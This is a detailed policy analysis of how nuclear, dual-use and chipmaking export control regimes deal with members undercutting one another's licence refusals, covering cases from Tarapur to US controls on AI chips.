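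Russia said the fuel was essential for safety. An American official quoted in *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord* (Wagner, 2000) said the deal "does not come close" to meeting the requirement. A Western diplomat quoted in *India Tests Ballistic Missile, Receives Uranium from Russia* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001) said that unsafe reactors should not operate and that fuel had no bearing on their safety.

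The objectors had the better argument, because India could have shut the reactors down when the fuel ran out. If a fuel shortage counts as a safety problem, the exception to the 1992 condition covers every delivery to an inspected reactor. Russian diplomats apparently also argued that the 1998 tests had made India a nuclear-weapon state in practice, so looser controls should apply, but accepting this would have rewarded India for testing.

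The group held a special meeting in December 2000, before the fuel arrived. According to GAO, 32 of 34 members declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. The group had 39 members at the time, so probably only 34 took part. Russia therefore heard objections from nearly every other major supplier, which is far more pressure than one licensing office can put on another.

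India nevertheless received 58 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in two lots in January and February 2001. Zee News put the cost at about 1.2 billion rupees, then roughly $25 million, and reported that the fuel would last five to six years. Several governments and the European Union protested to Moscow. On 16 February the U.S. Department of State called the shipment a violation and urged Russia to cancel the arrangement (*U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, 2001). The protests did not undo the sale, and Russia stayed in the group.

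In 2006 Russia used the same exception again. India's *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs to questions* (2006) says that Russia had notified the group and suggests that this was enough. The guidelines support that view, since they ask a supplier to inform the other members but don't require their approval. A minister told parliament that the fuel had reached India by August (Lok Sabha, *Supply of Low Enriched Uranium by Russia*, 2006).

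The American reaction was much milder this time. In July 2005 Washington had promised to seek a change in the group's rules so that India could buy nuclear fuel and technology, and to encourage its partners to consider supplying Tarapur in the meantime. A senior American official, quoted in Dawn's *Russia rejects US plea to delay supply N fuel for India*, said the delivery was "not good precedent" but had not been a major issue. The United States asked India not to use the fuel until the group had acted.

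In 2008 the group exempted India from the condition on inspections, mainly because the United States had changed its policy and urged the exemption. Russia signed new fuel contracts. Within eight years, the same kind of delivery had gone from a violation to a permitted sale, but the members never settled what the safety exception meant.

### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already signed contracts for two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, which, like India, does not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. For countries that joined after 1992, the group's inspection requirement applies only to agreements drawn up after they joined. According to several accounts in Arms Control Today's *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead*, members accepted that this exemption covered the second Chashma reactor but not any later ones.

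China then decided to build a third and a fourth reactor, arguing that both were part of a deal with Pakistan that predated its membership. In March 2011 Robert Blake, an American assistant secretary of state, said the new reactors would be inconsistent with the commitments China made when it joined. Western governments pressed China for more information at the group's meeting on 23 and 24 June, but China showed no sign of reconsidering, according to diplomats quoted in The Express Tribune's *West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties* (2011).

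The dispute depends on whether an old cooperation agreement also covers contracts signed under it years later. The guidelines partly support China, because they exempt earlier "agreements or contracts" for the original members but mention only agreements for later members. China could therefore argue that a new contract under an old agreement is not a new agreement. But on this reading, a government could sign a vague agreement with a friendly country, join the group the next day and keep selling that country reactors indefinitely.

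Members had tried to prevent such claims. In 2006, according to Eurasia Review's *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, they agreed by consensus that a government relying on an old agreement must produce documents, such as commercial contracts. China answered in mid-2011 that it had told the IAEA in 2004 about the reactors it intended to export to Pakistan. This was weak evidence, because it suggests that China was planning the sales before it joined, but not that it had already agreed with Pakistan to make them.

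Russia had made a similar claim about two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, citing a 1988 Soviet agreement. Washington said the two sides had signed no official agreement and that no money had changed hands. Russia and India concluded the deal, reportedly worth $2.6 billion, in November 2001. China could therefore cite Russia as another member that had revived an old project over American objections.

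The exemption for India had also weakened the case against China. According to Mark Hibbs on Arms Control Wonk (2011), China had gone along with the exemption but told the group that it favoured "non-discrimination". China could have requested a similar exemption for Pakistan, but the American Foreign Policy Council points out that members might have refused, and that selling reactors after a refusal would have been an open breach. China instead claimed that the old agreement covered the sale, which let it avoid requesting an exemption.

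The IAEA approved inspection arrangements for the two reactors. The United States insisted that the suppliers' group was the right place to discuss the sale, because the IAEA only had to ensure it could inspect these plants. But the group could not stop the project, and both reactors were producing electricity by the end of 2017. China meanwhile agreed to sell Pakistan another reactor. An American official told the Washington Free Beacon, for its article *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*, that members had discussed China's expanding cooperation with Pakistan at several annual meetings.

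### Chipmaking tools for China

In the dispute over chipmaking equipment, one member approved what another had refused. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (April 2002), the United States was the only Wassenaar member that considered China's purchases of such equipment a cause for concern. In 1986 the most advanced Chinese plants made chips with 5-micron features, compared with 1 micron in American plants. By 2001 Chinese plants had reached 0.18 microns and American plants 0.13. Much of China's progress came from foreign equipment and joint ventures with foreign companies.

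American officials told GAO that they had an unwritten practice of keeping China at least two generations behind the best commercial plants. The Commerce, Defense and State Departments denied that this was policy, although Commerce confirmed in its comments that it limited some exports this way. Still, the United States sold China a great deal. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, it reviewed applications worth nearly $1.6 billion for chipmaking equipment and materials, and formally refused about half a percent by value. It also returned 26% of the equipment applications without a decision.

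The dispute with Europe was therefore more about particular buyers than about China as a whole. The table lists the cases that GAO described.

| Chinese buyer | American decision | What the buyer obtained | Undercut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute | Refused a licence for a machine made by Emcore, May 1998 | An equivalent machine from Aixtron, in Germany | Yes |
| Nanjing Electronic Device Institute | Judged such exports harmful to national security | A German machine of the same type | Possibly |
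| Institute of Semiconductors, Beijing | Refused a licence for arsine and phosphine gas | The same gases, reportedly from Europe and Japan | Possibly |
| Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) | Delayed a decision on a machine made by ETEC, 2001 | A machine from Micronic, in Sweden | No, because there was no refusal |

The Hebei sale is the clearest undercut on the public record. Emcore wanted to sell an institute in Hebei a machine that deposits thin layers of material to make special chips, some of which go into missiles and satellites. The United States refused the licence on 9 May 1998 because it feared that the institute would divert the machine to military use. Germany's Aixtron then sold equivalent equipment to the same institute. Emcore lost a sale worth several million dollars, and the United States sent Germany a formal protest.

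Germany did not break a Wassenaar rule by approving the sale. But this was the only type of chipmaking equipment on the Sensitive List, so Germany should have reported the approval if it came within three years of the American refusal. GAO's account does not give the approval date or mention a notice.

A senior Wassenaar official told GAO that only a no-undercut rule could realistically relieve the competitive pressure to approve such exports. GAO understood such a rule as a promise to refuse exports that another member had refused. A duty to consult would probably have made little difference, because Germany did not share the American concern about such sales.

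The evidence about the gases is weaker. GAO's staff saw them in use at the Beijing institute, where an official said American controls had led it to buy them from European and Japanese companies. GAO did not check this claim. The Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting chemicals to China, including these gases, so the institute's supply may have been smuggled American goods.

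In the case GAO checked, SMIC cancelled its order with ETEC because the United States took too long to decide on it, and a Swedish company benefited from the delay. The United States later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to SMIC. Beck and Gahlaut's *Creating a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* gives a quite different picture. It cites reports that Germany and Sweden allowed sales of chipmaking machines to SMIC that the United States routinely barred, as an example of countries undercutting American controls. Those reports may concern other machines.

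### What confidentiality hides

GAO learned of the Hebei sale from industry rather than from a Wassenaar notice. It had asked members of the industry's trade association for examples of sales lost to foreign competitors because of refused licences. They offered six, and GAO could verify two, the Emcore and ETEC cases. Other lost sales may go unreported because the exporter never discovers who won the order, or because it depends on its government for the next licence and prefers not to complain.

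The State Department objected that GAO's draft contained a lot of Wassenaar information that the United States had promised to keep confidential. GAO issued a restricted version in February 2002 and a public one two months later. GAO assured officials that the examples in which it named companies came from public sources or from the companies and organisations themselves. The official notices that would show how often members undercut one another remain secret.

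Between 1998 and 2002 the U.S. State Department sent at least 34 protests to 11 regime members other than Russia, questioning whether proposed exports were consistent with their commitments. These protests give some idea of how many disputes outsiders miss. Some of the governments may have dropped the sale, while others may have explained why the concern was mistaken or gone ahead anyway. Disagreement was therefore common, but the number of protests doesn't indicate how often the seller gave way.

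### Evidence that the practice works

Officials and experts credit the regimes with substantial successes. State Department officials told GAO that the missile regime had helped end sensitive ballistic missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. One official said the regimes had caused delays and forced buyers to rely on elaborate purchasing networks and older technology. A former head of Wassenaar's secretariat, however, said there had been "no spectacular results" but that things would be worse without the arrangement.

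Many of these judgements come from people who worked for the regimes or represented governments in them, and they concern the whole system, including common lists, shared intelligence and diplomatic pressure. GAO concluded that nobody could attribute the successes to the regimes alone, and found that neither the United States nor the regimes had set criteria for measuring effectiveness. Even if export controls helped end Egypt's missile programme, that does not show whether any licensing office turned down a buyer because a colleague abroad had explained an earlier refusal.

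The State Department made a similar argument about chipmaking tools, calling it "almost axiomatic" that without controls China would have obtained better equipment sooner and with fewer restrictions on its use. The claim about timing is plausible, since even a buyer who finds another supplier loses some months. The claim about restrictions is less convincing because, although American licences limited what buyers could make with the equipment, officials in China had not checked any chipmaking equipment in five years.

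Governments have sometimes dropped a sale after another member objected. In March 1998 Ukraine, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, gave up plans to supply turbines for Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. The United States had pressed it to do so and agreed to nuclear cooperation with Ukraine in return. A licensing officer answering a colleague's question cannot offer that kind of deal.

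The Australia Group has perhaps the best record. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) finds that the group has been the most consistent of the four regimes at agreeing on changes to its control lists. It has also responded to failures. Governments considerably strengthened their controls on chemicals after the discovery in the late 1980s that Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Brockmann attributes part of the group's advantage to its members' similar political outlook, since it is the only regime without Russia.

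This record is good evidence that like-minded governments can keep a common list up to date, but only indirect evidence that they consult before undercutting one another. Governments that agree on which buyers are dangerous probably have fewer reasons to undercut, though. Brockmann cautions that even this group has had no major reform in the past ten years.

The public record would be misleading even if consultation usually worked. Suppose members consult about 100 applications, and the second government refuses 80 and approves 20. If disappointed exporters publicise a quarter of the approvals, the public hears of five failures and no successes. The public would hear the same if the second government refused only 20 and approved 80, and exporters publicised one approval in 16. A handful of known undercuts therefore does not show whether the procedure stops most bad sales or only a few.

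A refused sale leaves little for outsiders to notice. The buyer may not want to reveal what it was looking for, and the governments have promised confidentiality. The officials involved may not know whether consultation stopped the sale, because the second government might have refused anyway. A reactor sale that goes ahead is hard to hide, because the reactor takes years to build and the IAEA has to arrange inspections. The known failures therefore include the largest nuclear projects but probably exclude most sales of machine tools, chemicals and electronic parts.

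### What members did to the sellers

The other members protested to Russia and China, made public statements and discussed the sales at meetings. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not expel or suspend either country. In 2006 it agreed to demand documents for claims based on old agreements. This was a useful reform, but it gave members no means of acting against a government whose documents were unconvincing. The United States protested to Germany several times over sales of chipmaking equipment.

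Officials gave GAO several explanations for this restraint. Many commitments are vague or leave interpretation to each member, and members disagree about which buyers are dangerous. Because the regimes decide by consensus, a government accused of a violation can also block any collective decision against itself.

Beck and Gahlaut proposed replacing the four regimes with a single one in which a majority could identify violations and decide on remedies. Under that rule, the 32 governments that objected to the Tarapur shipment could have formally ruled against Russia, but they would still have needed a penalty that mattered more to Russia than its relationship with India. Russia could also have left the group, and the other members would then have had no agreed procedure for questioning its next sale.

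## Controls agreed outside Wassenaar since 2022

Wassenaar members have to report a refused export licence only if the item is on the Arrangement's control list. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to keep several new technologies off that list. Governments that wanted to control them have done so through their own laws, often with the same technical thresholds as each other. Adopting the same threshold does not by itself require a government to tell the others whom it has refused.

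### What members could still agree on

Wassenaar continued to function, and its members changed the list at every plenary from 2022 to 2025, as the table shows. The table draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the chair's statements for 2024 and 2025, and Brockmann and Héau for 2023.

| Plenary | New controls | Some other changes |
|---|---|---|
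| 2022 (the first since 2019, because of the pandemic) | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updated entries on high-performance computers and certain lasers |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Clarified entries on sonar, optical sensors and encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for producing metal alloy powders used in 3D printing | Clarified an entry on coated substrates for chipmaking |
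| 2025 | None mentioned | Updated entries on lasers and cameras; removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights |

Russia let through a control on submarine motors, but the larger proposals failed. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would propose controls on advanced chipmaking tools, but its trade minister expected that Russia might block them. Results on 3D printing were mixed. Members agreed in 2024 to control the technology for making the metal powders used in printing, but several governments put the most capable metal printers on their own lists instead.

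The blockage has other causes too. SIPRI points out that negotiating a new entry often takes a long time even without a Russian veto. The United States, which used to press hardest for new entries, has also become less involved. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments.

Russia's vetoes have affected the choice of chairs as well as the control lists. Brockmann and Héau report that in 2023 Russia would accept only a few states as chairs of the regimes it belongs to, and Brazil ended up chairing the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the same time. Wassenaar has still kept filling its posts. South Korea took over as chair of the plenary in January 2026, and the next meeting was due that December, in the Arrangement's thirtieth year.

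### The American exception for matching controls

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 18 entries to the US control list and revised nine others. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) covers quantum computers and their components, some chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printers, and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors. In this new design, the part that switches the current surrounds the channel the current flows through, which helps manufacturers make transistors smaller.

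The rule requires a licence to export these items to any country, including allies, but an exception called Implemented Export Controls waives this requirement for countries that have adopted controls equivalent to the American ones. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for countries of concern, such as China, and decides case by case for most other non-partner countries.

BIS judges equivalence item by item. The table shows the position as of 2 December 2024, according to BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

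| Item | Eligible countries besides the United States |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 |
| Scanning electron microscopes for chipmaking | 14 |
| Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | 13 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | 6 |
| Metal 3D printers | 5 |
| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | 5 |

Fourteen countries qualified for at least one item, and all of them belong to Wassenaar. Only five (Britain, Italy, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands) qualified for everything in the table. Japan qualified for quantum computers but not for the cooling systems that many of these computers need, which suggests that it had no equivalent control on those systems at the time. South Korea, one of the world's largest chip producers, did not qualify for any item.

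The exception is a clever incentive because it rewards governments for closing gaps and does not need Russia's consent. But a country's eligibility depends on whether it has adopted equivalent technical parameters, regardless of how it applies them. BIS's explanation of the exception mentions no duty to consult other governments or notify them of refusals. The only reports the rule requires are from exporters to BIS.

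Two countries with the same entry can therefore treat the same buyer differently. If the United States refuses to license a cryogenic cooler for a Chinese institute and a partner with an identical entry approves one, the partner has still implemented the control. The published criteria contain no provision for withdrawing the exception in that case. The partner also would not have to send the United States an undercut notice under Wassenaar's rules, because the cooler is not on Wassenaar's list.

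The error rates from the earlier examples give a rough estimate of how much sharing refusals would help. If the United States and the 14 eligible countries share a control list but not their refusals, a dangerous buyer who asks all 15 succeeds about 79% of the time. If the others learn of the first refusal, the buyer succeeds about 22% of the time. Both estimates are too high because far fewer countries make most of these items, but the difference remains large for any group of more than a few suppliers.

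### How the EU added items that Wassenaar had not adopted

Several EU member states, including France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands, had meanwhile written their own control lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that these lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A company could therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another, which was awkward for a common market.

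The European Commission wanted to add the items to the EU's common list, but the Dual-Use Regulation lets it amend that list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes or under treaties. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 8.9.2025* (2025) treats those commitments as sufficient, even though Wassenaar had not added the items to its own list.

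This is a loose reading of the text, because a commitment accepted as a member of a regime would normally mean one the regime had adopted. Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar, so it can hardly have accepted anything as a member. However, Wassenaar's commitments are political and each government implements them on its own, so a promise by 26 of its members is not very different in kind from a promise by all 42. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and the new list took effect on 15 November 2025.

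The 2025 additions and changes to the EU control list cover quantum computers, chipmaking and testing equipment, advanced programmable chips, heat-resistant coatings, metal 3D printers and machines for making peptides, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reports that Britain planned to adopt similar entries from 16 December 2025.

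These items are now on the EU's common list, so the EU's legal duty to consult before an undercut covers them. The EU update is therefore the only new arrangement that clearly connects one government's refusal to another's decision. But the duty applies only to EU members. If Finland refuses to license a cryogenic cooler for a trading company, and the company then tries Germany, Britain and Japan, only Germany must check for the Finnish refusal and consult Finland. Britain and Japan might never hear of the refusal.

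The EU and Britain number the new entries in a "500 series", while the United States uses a "900 series". Even in a voluntary exchange, a search by item number would miss matches between the two series, as with intrusion software, unless someone had prepared a table of equivalents.

More governments are likely to end up in this position. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia's veto led a growing number of states in 2025 to adopt controls on items that Wassenaar members had discussed but not agreed to control. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes the resulting systems for quantum technology as largely harmonised but legally separate.

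### Chipmaking tools: three governments and an unpublished understanding

The trade in quantum computers is still small. Chipmaking tools earn their manufacturers tens of billions of dollars a year, so controls on them are a much harder test of allies' willingness to hold back exports. The most important suppliers are in three countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, dominates lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon are Japanese, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American.

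The United States acted first and alone in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of equipment essential for making advanced chips. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it also restricted other supplies to plants that make such chips and to Chinese companies developing their own chipmaking tools. American companies complained that foreign competitors could take the orders. In late January 2023, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington. They have not published its terms, so outsiders can only compare the rules that followed.

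| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules took effect | October 2022, expanded from 2023 | September 2023, expanded in September 2024 | July 2023 |
| Equipment covered | A range of tools for making advanced chips | Advanced immersion lithography and some deposition tools | 23 types of tool, for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and other steps |
| Do the rules single out China? | Yes | No | No |
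| Special controls on unlisted supplies to advanced Chinese plants? | Yes | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |
| May national companies service restricted tools already in Chinese plants? | No | Yes | Yes |

One of the disagreements was over older lithography machines. ASML has never delivered its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. The Dutch rules of 2023 covered the better models of the previous generation, immersion machines, which project light through a layer of water, but left out two older immersion models. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over sales of those two models to Chinese plants making advanced chips, because the machines contained American parts. The Dutch government did not require its own licence for them until September 2024, so for about a year ASML needed American permission for some sales that required no Dutch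 licence.

Governments have found it harder to agree on servicing. These machines need frequent maintenance, spare parts and software, and a plant can quickly lose production without them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese plants, even equipment they would no longer allow to be sold new. American companies may not do so. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* says this difference persisted despite considerable diplomatic pressure from the Biden administration.

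China bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment while these rules were taking shape. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put equipment spending in China at about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, or from 14% to 36% of its total sales.

These figures show that the controls left a very large trade open, and that announcing a restriction long in advance can bring forward the purchases it is supposed to prevent. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their rules months before applying them, which gave Chinese companies good reason to order early. The figures do not show that the Netherlands undercut the United States. Early orders may explain some of the sales, many of the tools were for older kinds of chip that none of the three governments restricted, and SEMI's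 total includes American equipment.

A duty to report refusals might have helped less here than with ordinary dual-use goods. When a government is known to refuse nearly every sale of a certain tool to China, companies stop applying, so there are few denials to report. The three governments mainly disagreed about which tools and services to restrict, and they could settle that only by negotiating the rules themselves. Consultation is more useful in borderline cases, such as when a company in a third country orders a restricted tool and one government suspects it will end up in China.

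### American attempts to force alignment

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed to make the allies' rules match. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) announced a Senate version the same day. The sponsors wanted to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools they cannot build themselves, and to close the gap on servicing.

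Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* sets out the timetable:

1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, several departments and the intelligence director's office would identify the equipment and plants it covers.
2. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate equivalent country-wide controls with allied suppliers, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan.
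3. If the talks failed, the department would have to extend the foreign direct product rule, through which the United States claims licensing power over foreign goods made with its technology. The extended rule would cover any foreign tool containing American software, technology or components.

The last step would give Washington alone something close to the veto that each member had in COCOM. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) reported that the bill was still before Congress on 22 July.

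Its supporters reasonably complain that their own companies have lost service contracts to competitors whose governments share most of Washington's stated concerns, and that more than three years of diplomacy have not resolved the difference in controls. A deadline might make the Dutch and Japanese governments treat the matter as more urgent. The threat is credible because most advanced tools contain some American technology.

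But the threat also has drawbacks. SIPRI reports that some American observers expect such an effort to fail unless the United States resumes serious negotiations with its partners. The Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, so a Dutch minister asked to give up ASML's service business would want assurance that the United States won't trade away its own restrictions a month later. The threat would also give allied companies a reason to replace American parts, which would weaken the rule over time.

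The bill is intended to align the three governments' export decisions in advance. If all three refused to allow exports of any restricted tool to any Chinese plant, they would not need to consult about particular plants. The missile regime handles complete rockets in much the same way. This works only as long as the governments agree on the policy, and the bill would obtain that agreement partly through pressure.

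The table compares the substitutes on the question that matters for undercutting.

| Arrangement | Is there a common list? | Must governments report refusals to one another? | Must they consult before approving what another refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national controls | Roughly, with gaps | No general duty | No general duty |
| US exception of September 2024 | Yes, item by item | None in the published criteria | None in the published criteria |
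| EU list update of 2025 | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Yes, within the EU |
| US, Dutch and Japanese understanding of 2023 | Only in part | No published duty | No published duty |
| MATCH Act, if passed | Yes, by agreement or by US rule | Not among the aims its sponsors announced | Not among the aims its sponsors announced |

Officials in these countries may well share refusals anyway. Most of the governments are close allies, and delegates told Brockmann in 2019 that they preferred to give sensitive details to partners they trusted. But private exchanges depend on personal contacts, and a licensing officer in Slovenia, for example, may not be included.

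### China's objection and the suppliers' reply

China argues that export controls, both national and multilateral, deprive developing countries of technology for peaceful uses. Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su, writing for SIPRI in April 2026, describe how China has taken this argument to the United Nations. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolutions sponsored by China, each objecting to "undue restrictions". China's statements in 2022 left open the possibility of setting up alternatives to the regimes. The 2024 resolution was milder, calling only for states to formulate guiding principles "as appropriate".

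Many other countries made the complaint long before China did. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, have often said that suppliers' controls deny them technology that treaties entitle them to. They also have no vote on the lists. Brazil had no part in drafting the thresholds in the American rule of 2024, but because it is outside both Wassenaar and the rule's exception, a Brazilian university that wants a quantum computer would need a licence, which the US government would decide case by case.

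The suppliers reply that the regimes' controls apply to all destinations and serve purposes that the whole world has accepted. A binding 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to have suitable export controls against weapons of mass destruction. A licence requirement is also not a ban. The regimes admit new members, including India and Mexico, which were once sceptical of them. Countries outside the missile regime can formally adhere to its guidelines and receive briefings on changes to the list and meetings with the chair. Argentina and Brazil, as chairs of regimes in 2023, emphasised that controls should leave room for legitimate trade and development.

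This is a good defence of controls on nerve agent ingredients or centrifuge parts, but a much weaker one for controls on chipmaking tools, where the American rules single out China and the government says it also wants to preserve a technological lead. SIPRI's researchers warn that controls aimed at particular states can also damage the legitimacy of the regimes. A diplomat from a non-member country may not distinguish between a list that 42 governments agreed on and one that three of them settled privately.

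China's own conduct weakens its case. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of more and more critical minerals, including some that few people consider dual-use, and its controls go well beyond the regimes' lists. It also claims authority over foreign companies that re-export Chinese items, a practice it used to condemn when the United States did it. In 2025 it added more than 50 entities to its "unreliable entity" list, up from four in 2024. Each side can now cite the other's controls to justify its own, which makes it harder to convince buyers in third countries that an export was refused only for security reasons.

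### A fifth regime or repairs to the old one

Since 2023, researchers and former officials, mainly Americans, have proposed a new regime to replace Wassenaar or work alongside it. A group without Russia could add quantum computers to a common list in months. It could also include from the start the duty to consult that Wassenaar's founders rejected. For the most advanced tools, even a small group could be useful, because few countries make them.

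SIPRI's researchers favour repairing the existing regimes. They note that proposals for a breakaway group have won little support and that the regimes have continued to function. Wassenaar's experts also did much of the technical work behind the new national controls, having discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before governments adopted entries on their own. The Arrangement's system for sharing export licence refusals still exists, and many countries outside it copy its control list. A breakaway group would have to build a comparable system and persuade those countries to follow a second list.

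One of their suggestions is to reconsider China's applications to join the three regimes it remains outside. This might encourage China to bring its controls closer to the common lists, but its membership would create a serious problem in Wassenaar, where it would gain a veto over new entries and receive the other members' denial notifications. Because members report only refusals of sales to non-members, they would also no longer have to report refusing a Chinese buyer. Starting more cautiously, for example with regular technical talks, would avoid these effects.

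The case for a new regime rests heavily on Russia's blocking of new entries in Wassenaar. That explains why Wassenaar has no entry for quantum computers, but not why the Netherlands and Japan service tools that American companies are barred from servicing, since Russia took no part in the negotiations over those tools. A similar disagreement among allies let Germany supply the Hebei institute in the years after Washington refused it in 1998. A fifth regime would include the same allies, with the same commercial interests. The Netherlands could block an entry as easily as Russia does now if the regime decided by consensus, and might not join if it decided by majority.

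A smaller step looks more promising than either plan. The governments that already have matching controls could agree to notify one another when they refuse a licence for those items and to consult before undercutting a refusal, while staying in Wassenaar for everything else. They would not need a new secretariat or Russia's consent. The United States could make participation a condition of its licence exception, which would give partners a commercial reason to join. EU members already consult one another about the same items, so the main task would be to connect them with Britain, Japan, the United States and a few others. It is less certain that Washington would accept the duty for its own exports, because its partners would then be entitled to ask why it had approved a sale they had refused.

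## Applying the procedure to AI chips

Governments can consult about a refused sale only if they agree that the item is controlled and have some way of learning about the refusal. AI chips mostly don't meet either condition, because the main controls are American and no regime has adopted them.

### What the United States controls

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. The United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the technical thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). On the US control list, entry 3A090 covers the chips and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. One company asked BIS to exempt products with only one controlled chip. BIS refused because exporters could then have avoided the control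 by installing chips in larger products.

The first version of the rule counted "operations" without defining them, and companies complained that they couldn't calculate the figure. BIS replaced it with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, uses the same measure and gives the formula:

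TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied).

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count it as two operations, so an officer can calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring twice as high just because it works on numbers half as long. TPP doesn't count the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros.

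*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) sets out the thresholds, which also use performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). A chip falls under the entry if it meets any one row of the table.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
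| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export under these limits. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, a little over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is about 2.9. This is the usual weakness of rules that replace a judgement with a measurement, since a company can design a product to fall just under the limit.

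### What Wassenaar covers

No regime has an entry based on TPP. BIS controls AI chips for "regional stability" but generally uses "national security" for items on Wassenaar's list. In 2023 it removed a national security control from some of the related know-how, saying it had never intended one. So when the United States refuses to export a loose AI chip, it has no Wassenaar denial to report. If Japan approved the same sale, it would not have to notify anyone.

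Complete servers are different because Wassenaar has long controlled fast computers, under an entry numbered 4A003 on the American list. Its threshold is set in "adjusted peak performance", which counts calculations with 64-bit numbers, the kind that scientists use in simulations. When that threshold was 29 weighted teraflops and about to rise to 70, BIS confirmed in answer to a question that one computer could exceed both the 4A003 threshold and the new AI thresholds.

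Nvidia's H200 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The formula multiplies this by 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the type of processor, so a server with eight H200s scores about 480 or 160, both well above Wassenaar's threshold of 70. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, because AI models use shorter numbers and Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 64-bit capacity. The B300 server therefore falls below the threshold, even though it is much better for AI.

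Even the H200 server is not on the Sensitive List. The US copy of that list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774*, has only one computer entry, 4A001.a.2, which covers radiation-hardened computers.

| Item | On Wassenaar's list? | How members report a refusal | Notice after an undercut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip shipped on its own | Not for its AI performance | No report | No |
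| Server with eight H200s | Yes, but not as a sensitive item | Twice a year, in aggregate | No |
| Server with eight B300s | Not for its computing performance | No report | No |

Purely national controls are not new. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* describes some nuclear-related items as "controlled only by the United States". AI chips are unusual in how much trade depends on one country's rules.

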